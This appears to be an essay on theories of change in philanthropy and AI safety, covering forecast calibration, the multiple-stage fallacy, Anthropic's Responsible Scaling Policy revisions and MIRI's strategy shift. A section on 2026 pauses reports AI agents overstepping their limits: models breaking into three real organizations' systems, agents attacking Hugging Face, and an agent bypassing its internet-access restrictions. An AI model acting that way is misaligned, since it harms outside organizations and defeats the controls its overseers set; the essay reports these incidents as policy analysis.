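The foundation's diagram had no box for whether principals would be willing to give low ratings. Hiring, training and pay all relied on ratings that separated strong teachers from weak ones, so every route to better teaching depended on this early step. When schools rated nearly everyone effective, all the routes became weaker. Schools couldn't dismiss weak teachers they hadn't identified, and the scores may not have been detailed enough to show what training a teacher needed.

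The high ratings may not have reflected better teaching. Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that observers had become more generous, and the researchers' separate measure of teaching showed little improvement.

Specialists did not foresee this either. The education researcher Matthew Kraft admits in Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?* that he expected ratings to move the other way and underestimated the personal side of the process. Principals preferred to help teachers rather than dismiss them, and they rewarded effort with an extra point on a scale of only four or five points.

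Part of the plan also had little to fix, because low-income minority students had roughly the same access to effective teaching as other students when the program began. The foundation could have made a good baseline measurement of that access the first step in its theory of change, before paying for ways to redistribute teachers.

Early signs of progress were misleading. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found that five of their six estimates of the effect on achievement were improving, and suggested that the reforms might eventually have a positive effect. The following year's results did not show the broad improvement the foundation wanted. High school English scores rose in the charter schools and in Pittsburgh relative to similar schools, but younger charter school pupils did worse in mathematics.

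The evaluation has limits. Three of the four states began attaching consequences to teachers' evaluations at around the same time, so the comparison schools were trying similar ideas. The study covered only seven sites, and Kraft points out that the evaluators had only a short pre-program period for comparison. He thinks the results rule out moderate or large benefits but provide little evidence about small ones.

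The evaluation also cannot show which part of the theory was wrong. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), the final report by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, lists incomplete delivery, outside events, too little time and a flawed theory as possible explanations, alone or together. The foundation clearly expected too much, since its staff believed the program would greatly improve students' results. But without published probabilities for the separate links, nobody can calculate how overconfident they were about each one.

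### Funders check their own forecasts

Some funders write down probabilities. Longview Philanthropy makes predictions about its grants. When staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Open Philanthropy's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) compared 743 of these predictions with what happened. The predictions covered all of the funder's work, including farm animal welfare and global health as well as AI.

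The table uses Prieto's counts. A prediction made with exactly 80 percent confidence belongs to the 70–80 group.

| Confidence | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

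A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, 70 percent of the things they predict with 70 percent confidence come true. Open Philanthropy's staff were fairly well calibrated. They were overconfident when they were almost certain, but they made only eight such predictions. Their predictions at 70–80 percent confidence also came true slightly less often than they expected. That error would be small for a single prediction, but it would matter if six such predictions all had to come true.

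Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If about half of all predicted events happen, someone who answers "50 percent" every time will be well calibrated but uninformative. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

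The staff therefore knew roughly how uncertain they were, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Spending longer might improve the forecasts, though he was unsure whether it would be worth the extra time.

Of the seven examples Prieto gives, three are early steps: hiring analysts, placing staff in more countries, and finding advocates to fund. The others range from a vaccine trial to whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Because Prieto did not report early steps separately, the good calibration is only indirect evidence against the charge that funders are too optimistic about them. It is also weak evidence about distant outcomes, since only 13 percent of the predictions were about events four or more years away, and a grantee can hire all the analysts it promised without changing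 any policy.

The unscored predictions leave more room for doubt. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had not marked 602 as true or false. Scores for 487 were overdue, mainly because staff waited until they considered renewing the grant. They had marked the other 115 "not assessed". Some of these were too vague to judge or would have taken too long to check, and some concerned grants that Open Philanthropy never made.

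Others depended on a condition that was never met. If staff predict that a bill will pass provided a committee approves it, and the committee refuses, the prediction gets no score. Leaving it unscored is correct for judging whether approval leads to passage, but the failed early step then goes unrecorded unless somebody also made a prediction about the committee. Another 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could score them as false.

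The person who made a prediction usually also scored it later, which could lead to generous scores in unclear cases. Nobody knows how the missing results would change the table.

GiveWell, which funds global health programs, found a similar pattern in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), which covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. The researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely. They and their grantees were also often too optimistic about timing, as the planning fallacy would suggest.

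GiveWell has since compared the results of several grants with its original estimates. In 2022 it gave about $65 million to a program that installs chlorine dispensers so households can treat their drinking water. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had expected. The program's health benefits all depended on this early step. The grantee's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use, but a separate study in Kenya led GiveWell to commission independent surveys. GiveWell then decided not to renew the funding.

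The errors went in both directions. A program in Nigeria that pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated reached about twice as many children as GiveWell had expected, at half the cost per child. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* estimates that the initial $17 million grant prevented 7,900 deaths, against a forecast of 4,300. The same review found that a vitamin A program would prevent about 450 deaths instead of 2,200, mainly because fewer children were deficient and more were already getting the vitamin than researchers had thought. These few cases show that estimates can be badly wrong even in a field with good data, but they don't show that funders always overestimate.

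### When multiplying gives too low an answer

Multiplying the probabilities of its steps can also make a good plan look hopeless. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

One surprising result does not prove that a forecast was unreasonable. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, saw a general mistake in this kind of reasoning, which he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People list many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply the probabilities together. According to Yudkowsky, they overlook that success at the early stages should make later success more likely, are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, and forget that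 there may be other ways to reach the goal.

These mistakes can have a large effect. If each of the institute's six links really has a 95 percent chance of holding, its plan has a 74 percent chance of success, but a cautious critic who gives each link 80 percent will put the plan's chance at only 26 percent.

Dividing the plan differently can reveal the mistake. Three links at 80 percent each give a total probability of 51 percent. If someone splits each link in two and again gives every link 80 percent, the total falls to 26 percent, although the plan hasn't changed. To keep the total at 51 percent, each of the six shorter links needs a probability of about 89 percent. Anyone whose total changes with the number of links should reconsider the probabilities.

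Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with the marble experiments because the two concern different ways of estimating. People in the experiments judged a whole series at once and overestimated the chance that every event in it would happen, whereas he was criticizing people who split a claim into stages, multiply, and get too low a number. Planners can make either mistake, so it is worth estimating a plan's chance of success both ways and finding out why the answers differ.

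The objection is strongest when the steps share a common cause, when someone has split the plan into many small steps, or when the chain leaves out other ways to reach the goal. For instance, if a bill has passed one chamber by a wide margin, the public support behind that vote probably makes the other chamber more likely to pass it. The objection is weak when the steps are all necessary, each depends on different people, and the probabilities already take the earlier steps into account. A charity that needs a supplier, a city council and a group of landlords to cooperate can't dismiss a low product of those probabilities as a fallacy.

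### When a low chance is enough

A low chance of success is not always a reason to reject a grant, even when the estimate is correct. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued that a funder should be willing to support projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

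Suppose a foundation makes twenty grants of $1 million. Each has a 5 percent chance of producing a benefit worth $100 million and otherwise achieves nothing. Each grant has an expected benefit of $5 million, which makes it better than a project certain to produce $2 million. The chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is 64 percent.

The foundation still has to get the 5 percent roughly right. If the true chance is 1 percent, each grant has an expected benefit of only $1 million, and the safe project is better. The foundation would take a long time to discover the error from its results. Twenty failures in a row would happen 36 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent and 82 percent of the time if it were 1 percent, so a foundation with no successes could easily believe it had just been unlucky.

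Karnofsky's argument is strongest when the possible benefit is very large, failures do little harm, and the grants do not all depend on the same step. Sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant will help or harm, weakens the argument because some failures may increase the danger. A shared early step also weakens it, because the grants can then all fail together. For example, if all twenty grants rely on AI companies adopting new safety methods, none will succeed if the companies refuse.

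A funder of long shots can gain a lot from testing early steps. Suppose half of the twenty projects will fail at their first step, and a $50,000 pilot can show which ones. Testing all twenty costs $1 million, and funding the ten that pass costs another $10 million. If the pilots are accurate and the projects can wait for the results, the foundation can expect as many successes as before for $11 million instead of $20 million.

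## Why theories of change are slow to be revised

Testing an early step saves money only if someone acts on the result. GiveWell did so when it stopped paying for chlorine dispensers that few people used. But critics say most organizations write a theory of change once and then don't revise it.

How hard a theory of change is to revise depends on which part has to change. The cycling charity could revise its *activities* in an afternoon by moving its stand from the station to a college where fewer cyclists own lights. It could revise a *causal link* if it learned that lights don't make drivers less likely to hit cyclists. It might then campaign for cycle paths, but its volunteers would have to learn how to lobby a city council and admit that the lights were a mistake. If it changed its *goal* from reducing injuries after dark to getting more people cycling, it might have to return money to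 a donor who had paid to prevent injuries.

### What discourages revision

Even the stand may be hard to move if the plan is also a contract. Suppose the funder pays half the grant in advance and the rest once the charity proves it has handed out 500 sets of lights at the station. A volunteer who notices that most commuters already own lights has a reason to keep quiet until all 500 sets have been handed out.

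Craig Valters's *Theories of Change in International Development* examines The Asia Foundation, which used theories of change to communicate, learn and account for its work. Valters concluded that these uses conflict. Staff often found writing the theories helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain their programs, but some of the theories suited donors' interests better than the circumstances of the people affected. In the Justice and Security Research Programme's *Six Key Findings on the Use of Theories of Change* (2014), he blames this on the imbalance of power between donors and the organizations they fund. When a donor mainly wants proof of results, those who depend on its funding gain nothing by reporting that a causal link has failed.

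Valters suggests holding aid programs accountable for learning. In a 2015 post for ODI, a British development institute, he points out that people praise managers in business and football for adapting to changing circumstances, and proposes that aid programs should have to show how much they have learned, how they adapted, and why it mattered. But lessons are even easier to claim than results. A funder could address this by asking for one decision that the grantee changed and the evidence that led to the change. In his paper *Theories of Change* (2015), Valters concedes that no new tool can by itself fix the incentives that block learning.

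Causal links are harder to give up than activities because people stake their reputations on them. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports a psychology experiment in which business students chose which of a company's divisions should get research money, then learned that their chosen division had done badly. In the next round, they gave it more money than did students who had taken over someone else's bad choice.

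Staff may also have skills that suit only one route. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to explain whole networks, its members could use the same skills on smaller problems. A training program that decided AI safety already had enough researchers could not reuse its staff's skills so easily.

A change of goal looks suspicious, often with good reason, because a failing organization can declare success by switching to an easier goal. Donors therefore need to know whether the goal changed before or after the bad results.

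Nobody can cut off a foundation's money for revising its strategy, but *Eyes Wide Open* (Patrizi, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) describes three traps that keep foundations from learning. *Linearity and certainty bias* means presenting a strategy as a predictable sequence, with more confidence than anyone has. The *autopilot effect* occurs when a foundation does most of its thinking before it approves a strategy and then assumes that only delivery remains. *Indicator blindness* means tracking whether the plan is on schedule, using numerical indicators, without asking whether the plan still makes sense. The traps reinforce each other, since staff who have presented a plan as certain will naturally choose indicators of delivery.

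There seem to be no good figures on how often foundations revise their theories of change, so the claim that they revise them too rarely depends on case studies and evaluators' experience. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a foundation that never changes its theory may be stubborn or may have been right.

### What Anthropic expected in 2023

Anthropic has published a theory of change for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own AI models. It has since revised the theory and publicly explained which parts it thinks failed.

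The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. Anthropic (2023) also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

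The pledge was supposed to give the company's own researchers a reason to work on safety, because they would have to solve the relevant safety problems before they could train a more powerful model. Anthropic (2023) also hoped that rivals would adopt the same standard, so that companies would compete to solve these problems in a "race to the top", and that policymakers would find the document useful.

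Anthropic (2026) later added two links to this account. When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the company would show the evidence to other companies and governments, and they would agree to act. By the time models reached the highest levels, governments would help with safeguards that no single company could manage. Anthropic described these links after the fact, so hindsight may have shaped them.

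The pledge to pause was the most specific part of the plan. Most of the other links had no deadline or threshold, so it was unclear how many rivals had to copy the policy, or how soon, for Anthropic to call that link a success.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and reviewed its old expectations.

| Expected effect | Anthropic's assessment in 2026 |
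|---|---|
| The policy pushes staff to build stronger safeguards | It did. Researchers built better filters for dangerous requests, and the level 3 safeguards went into use in May 2025 |
| Rivals adopt similar policies | They did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months |
| Voluntary policies shape the law | Partly. California, New York and the EU began to require safety frameworks, but the US government moved slowly |
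| Thresholds produce agreement about the risks | Mostly not. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold |
| Governments help with the hardest safeguards | Not so far, and a RAND report says the strictest level of security is not currently possible |

The failure over thresholds weakened the theory most. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

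Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strongest security standards, meant to stop theft by governments, are now recommendations for the industry. The policy also drops the general pledge to pause. Under the policy, Anthropic will still delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet match them.

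Anthropic replaced the pledge with Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. The reports must also cover missed goals and explain why a model's benefits justify its risks.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compared the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research group. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and lowered only its promises for the future. Under one of the old thresholds, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The single new threshold for AI research is higher, at a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

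Anthropic had revised its activities several times before Version 3.0. In 2024, for instance, it extended the maximum gap between full evaluations from three months to six. Version 3.0 also changed causal links, since Anthropic now expects publicity about risks to produce some of the effects it once expected from thresholds.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic also changed its goal. The 2023 policy stated that dangerous models from other companies would not justify dangerous models from Anthropic. Version 3.0 allows the company to argue that its models add little to a risk competitors have already created, if it admits the risk and its board approves. Anthropic used to promise to keep the danger from its own models acceptable, and now it aims to reduce the danger from the whole industry. Those goals conflict if pausing would let a less careful company take the lead.

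### Learning or retreat

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he has a stake in defending it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says it corrects design flaws. The old policy worked well where the target was ambitious but achievable. For example, to make its models hard to trick into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and the public commitment persuaded them to do so.

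The higher levels had the opposite effect. Many people at Anthropic understood level 4 to require protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff knew that declaring a model dangerous enough for level 4 could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were safe, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

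He had pushed for the change for about a year. He had always seen the 2023 policy as a first draft, but other people treated it as a binding promise to the public, which made it difficult to revise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi defends the other reading and argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The employees used this claim to defend working there, and the company benefited from their confidence.

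Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the first version also had an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much broader. The pledge was therefore weaker than many people thought, but they had good reason to trust it, and the company did not correct them.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because an organization can learn that a promise was a mistake and still owe something to the people who relied on it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its word. Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

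Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also note that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### The pauses of 2026

Both readings imply predictions. Thezvi expects Anthropic to keep releasing models in almost any circumstances, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts it. Karnofsky did not believe a policy like this one would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone," as Futurism reported.

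Within six months, companies had begun to pause. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests.

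OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, went further. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold, until August 28, on the company's largest planned training run. In late September, after an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

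Anthropic's pause does not meet thezvi's condition. It lasted weeks and covered only part of the company's training, and 9to5Mac reported the release of a new Claude model the day after the post. But the pause counts against the idea that a company without a pledge will never stop anything.

OpenAI's pauses are a harder test for Anthropic's reasoning, because OpenAI stopped work while its rivals carried on. OpenAI also made safeguards a condition of resuming, which is close to the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. Karnofsky can reply that most of these pauses followed accidents, not test results. That supports his view that thresholds rarely persuade anyone. One partial exception involved OpenAI's Astra model. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's own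 safety framework. OpenAI began to release Astra less than a month later.

These cases show that a visible accident can make a company stop for weeks, with or without a pledge. A pledge like Anthropic's would matter most before any accident, when the only warning is a test result that people can argue about. Nobody has yet seen a company pause for long, at great cost, because of such a result.

The race to the top also has some new evidence in its favor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow progress together, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic's experience with its first policy is a reason to wait and see what the two companies do.

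By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy four more times. The changelog of the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, so the claim that people seldom revise their theories does not fit this case. But the number of versions doesn't show how quickly Anthropic dropped a part of its theory that had failed. In May 2025, the company put its level 3 safeguards into use without being able to show that the risk was high. Nine months later, it dropped the theory that thresholds would settle such questions.

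### MIRI gives up on its own research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on AI alignment, took years to change direction even though it had no competitors to overtake it and no products to delay. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024), turned to public awareness and governance research only in 2023, and spent much of the following year hiring and training new staff.

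MIRI kept its goal but lost faith in one causal link in its theory of change. It had hoped that research would show how to make very advanced AI safe before anyone built it. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving the problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Both changes came from judgments about the whole field, and MIRI did not point to any single test that its research had failed.

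MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research and created teams for communications and for the technical side of governance. A member of its communications team wrote that the shift was a large part of why MIRI looked quieter from the outside in 2024 than in 2023. Its status as a tax-exempt charity also limited its work in Washington. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* doubted whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach. The same difficulty with skills may explain part of the delay between giving up one approach and starting another.

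MIRI and Anthropic drew opposite lessons about politics. MIRI moved toward government action because its research seemed too slow, while Anthropic lowered its commitments partly because governments had done so little. Both could be responding sensibly to their own situations, but their plans depend on different assumptions about whether governments will act in time.

MIRI's new plan will be hard to revise. In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the plan's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide "before it is too late," and said MIRI believed nothing less would prevent disaster. If that is right, slow progress with governments is no reason to switch plans. MIRI could still write down what would change its mind, such as a research result that made it think alignment was solvable in ten years, or no major government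 supporting a halt by the date MIRI expected one to.

### Making revision more likely

The simplest remedy is to schedule a review before anyone knows the results. Valters suggests light methods that don't need a toolkit, such as the timelines and program diaries The Asia Foundation uses to test its strategies. He compares a theory of change to a compass rather than a map because its users discover the route as they go. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a stricter kind of review because the company must publish them on schedule and discuss the goals it missed. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades itself, and Williams and Freund found that its policy requires outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

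A review date makes people discuss the plan, but they can still decide to carry on. A *stopping condition* is stricter because the organization decides in advance what result would make it give up an activity or a causal link, and what it would do instead.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing choice. It helped to set a minimum target in advance and agree to change policy if it was missed. It also helped to judge people by how they made the decision instead of by its outcome, which is close to Valters's accountability for learning. But this was a laboratory study, and the subjects' decisions did not put colleagues' jobs at risk.

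Anthropic's pledge to pause was also a stopping condition, and its history suggests how to write a better one. The condition has to depend on a result people can observe, whereas Anthropic's staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The organization also has to be able to bear the consequence, or the people judging the result will be under pressure to decide that the condition has not been met. It also helps if those people have no stake in the outcome. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, they are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company.

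The hypothetical AI policy institute could do all of this easily. It might agree with its funder that if fewer than four of the twelve legislative staff ask for its data by June 30, it will stop the briefings and spend the remaining $40,000 finding out where the staff get their information. The funder would count the requests. Because the institute would keep the money either way, its researchers would have less reason to argue that a polite email counts as a request.

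Such a rule can also end a plan that would have worked. Suppose a foundation supports 100 institutes at $1 million a year each. Half of them have a sound theory of change, but nobody knows which. Sixty percent of the sound plans show a first result within one year and 90 percent within two. Ten percent of the unsound plans show one by luck within one year and 20 percent within two.

| Stop if there is no result after | Sound plans stopped | Unsound plans stopped |
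|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two years | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Waiting for the second year costs $65 million, because 65 institutes have no result after the first. The wait saves 15 sound plans, at about $4.3 million each, but also lets five more unsound plans through. If a sound plan is worth $10 million to the foundation, the extra year is a good investment. If it is worth $3 million, the foundation should stop funding institutes without results after one year, even though it will lose some good ones.

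The planning fallacy leads people to set deadlines too early, which makes them more likely to abandon a plan too soon. A missed deadline is therefore weaker evidence against a plan than it looks. Switching routes is disruptive, as it was for MIRI in 2024, and organizations that switch too often may never stay with one route long enough to learn whether it works.

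## Whether funders should require a theory of change

Requiring a theory of change gives applicants a reason to leave out their doubts. In *The Power of Theories of Change* (2010), Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation argued that funders and applicants still benefit from the requirement. He was responding to grantmakers who thought it was intrusive, and people have disputed his view since.

Brest used "theory of change" more narrowly than most. He called an organization's plan for achieving impact its strategy, or logic model. He used "theory of change" for the general belief behind the plan, which several charities might share. One example is the belief that regular visits from nurses help first-time mothers become better parents.

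### Brest's argument

His reasons come down to four claims and a conclusion:

1. Writing a theory of change makes an organization state clearly what it is trying to achieve.
2. The funder can look for weak links before there are any results.
3. Evaluators know what to measure, so they can test whether the theory is right.
4. Other organizations can copy what works and drop what doesn't.
5. Funders should therefore ask for a theory of change, and for stronger evidence as the work matures.

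The second claim matters most when a funder is deciding on a grant. Brest points out that anyone can check on a calculator whether the square root of 7 is 2.645. Checking whether a youth club improves its members' lives is much harder, so for the first few years the funder has to go by whether the theory is plausible. He adds that confidence in the theory justifies patience. A funder who understands why a program needs five years is less likely to demand results after two.

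For the last step, Brest borrowed three stages from the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which supports youth programs. At first, an organization needs only a plausible theory, a good reputation and some stories of success. Over the next several years, it collects systematic data and compares participants with similar young people outside the program. It needs a rigorous evaluation, such as a randomized trial, only at the third stage. The foundation includes the cost of evaluation in its grants.

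KIPP, a group of American charter schools with long days and high expectations, roughly followed this path. Two teachers started it in the mid-1990s. Donald and Doris Fisher, founders of the clothing company Gap, made a large commitment in 2000, when the evidence was still anecdotal. A 2005 evaluation with limited methods found a large benefit for pupils, and by 2008 KIPP was ready for a randomized trial.

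### What an ordinary proposal already contains

Albert Ruesga, then head of the Greater New Orleans Foundation, argued in his 2011 conference talk *Philanthropy's Albatross* that funders do little to improve grantmaking by requiring an explicit theory of change beyond what grantees usually put in their proposals. This is mainly an objection to Brest's first claim. An ordinary proposal already names a problem, some activities and the results the applicant expects. If the cycling charity writes that it will give lights to 500 cyclists so that fewer of them get hurt after dark, that sentence contains the whole chain.

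The sentence leaves out the assumption that these cyclists don't already own lights, but a funder could raise that in a short phone call. But the hypothetical AI policy institute's plan has a longer chain of six links, and a funder would have to ask about each of them. An ordinary proposal can also leave out the middle years, as the plans for community initiatives did, without anyone noticing.

The size of the grant matters too. Suppose 200 charities apply for 20 grants of $20,000, and each spends 15 hours on a theory of change, at $40 an hour. Together they spend $120,000 to compete for $400,000, and 180 of them get nothing. If the foundation asks only 40 finalists for the document, the cost falls to $24,000. If the grants are $2 million each, the full $120,000 is only 0.3 percent of the total awarded. A funder of small grants therefore has good reason to follow Ruesga's advice, or at least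 to ask only finalists for a theory of change.

### Change that does not fit into boxes

Darren Walker, who led the Ford Foundation, had previously worked for a grantee, the Abyssinian Development Corporation in Harlem, where funders wanted a neat framework for its neighborhood programs. He objected in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and many colleagues "sometimes felt imprisoned" by logic frameworks and theories of change that oversimplified how their work would affect the community.

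If Walker is right, the funders' demand had the opposite of the effect Weiss wanted. That would undermine Brest's second claim, because a funder can't find a weak link that the applicant has left out to keep the diagram tidy.

Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British foundation Nesta from 2011 to 2019, also thought the usual diagrams were far too linear. In Nesta's *What’s wrong with theories of change?*, he describes the system maps he used to recommend instead, which show the many causes that affect a problem, how strong the evidence is for each connection, and who has the power to influence it. He had tried and failed to stop his colleagues from using the phrase "theory of change", but he supported the basic idea. Nesta's lowest standard of evidence is a plausible account of how actions lead to results, and he reports that a surprising share of projects struggle to meet it.

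Sean Stannard-Stockton, an adviser to donors, raised the related objection that a theory learned from one attempt at social change may not apply to the next. Brest accepted this for some kinds of work, such as advocacy, where a group may have to change its whole strategy after an election. But a charter school can refine one theory for years, because next year's pupils will be much like this year's.

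Brest's example is California Forward, a group funded partly by Hewlett that wanted to reform the state's government. It needed one theory about why a reform, such as having a nonpartisan commission draw electoral districts, would help, and another about whose decisions it had to influence. The funders agreed with the group's leaders on the general aims but, in Brest's view, had to let them choose which reforms to pursue and when. Walker similarly thought foundations should care about outcomes without dictating how grantees achieve them. He and Brest disagree more about whether a grantee should have to put its reasoning in writing first.

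### Trial and error

Mulgan also questioned whether people need to know why something works. In Nesta's *Why Why?*, he points out that companies made penicillin long before anyone understood in detail how it acts on cells. Psychologists use many treatments without a reliable account of how they work. He prefers a rough approach that works to a complete theory that nobody can act on.

This challenges Brest's third claim, since people can test an activity without a theory behind it. The cycling charity could give away lights at a station, a college and a market, then count how many of the cyclists from each place are using them two weeks later. If the college does best, the charity can move its stand there without knowing why it did best.

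Trial and error works when results are quick, visible and frequent. A doctor can see within days whether a patient given penicillin is recovering. The cycling charity can also count lights quickly, but with 500 cyclists it may see too few injuries to learn which site prevents more of them. It then needs a reason to believe that more lights mean fewer injuries, which is part of its theory of change.

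People can also act on a belief for years without testing it properly. Americans long disagreed about whether teaching only abstinence reduces teenage pregnancy, and Brest suspects that ideology influenced which programs they supported. Congress funded a large study in 1997. According to Brest, the results, reported in 2007, strongly indicated that such programs did not work. Evaluators could test the approach without a separate theory from every applicant because many programs shared the same one.

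### Who decides which theory to copy

Brest's fourth claim assumes that funders and grantees learn from each other, but funders control the money. Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, complained about funder planning that imposes "wearying and unnecessary demands" on applicants. William Schambra, a conservative critic of strategic philanthropy, was harsher in Nonprofit Quarterly. Writing in the voice of a neighborhood group, he describes a foundation that trusts a health official's degrees more than the group's knowledge of its own streets and sends the group home "not with a check, but with a copy of Paul Brest's book."

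Kristi Kimball, who worked for Brest at Hewlett, worried that a grant from a respected foundation makes one approach look legitimate and the others weaker. She wanted funders to support many ways of improving schools. Brest answered that no foundation has enough money and staff to support them all properly, and that one funder can specialize as long as others support the alternatives. That is a fair answer in a field with many foundations, but it is weaker in AI safety, where an applicant whose theory Coefficient Giving rejects may have few other funders to approach.

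Brest also thought funders seldom impose eccentric theories, because they pick up their ideas from the whole field. He compared this to Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus at the same time. But a whole field can share a mistake, as when both specialists and the Gates Foundation misjudged how principals would rate their teachers.

Devon Kearney, who has worked with human rights groups for more than 20 years, answered Brest in Alliance magazine. He thinks every organization needs a theory of change, but that all such theories are wrong. Planners often produce them in a week, and the causes of social problems are still in dispute. He fears that demands for measurement will favor large organizations that can afford it and push grantees toward modest goals they are sure to meet. He suggests that funders map all the plausible theories in a field and support as many as they can.

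Kearney's worry about expensive trials applies mainly to Brest's last stage. KIPP, for example, received the Fishers' money years before its randomized trial. Kearney's own proposal also depends on theories of change, because a funder can't map them without knowing what they are. But the funder could work them out itself. *Theory of Change, Monitoring, and Evaluation* (2020), a chapter of a guide for donors, presents theories of change as a way to find and vet organizations. A donor could draft the theory from an ordinary proposal and ask the applicant to correct it. This would take less of the applicant's time, though some applicants may hesitate to correct the person deciding on their grant.

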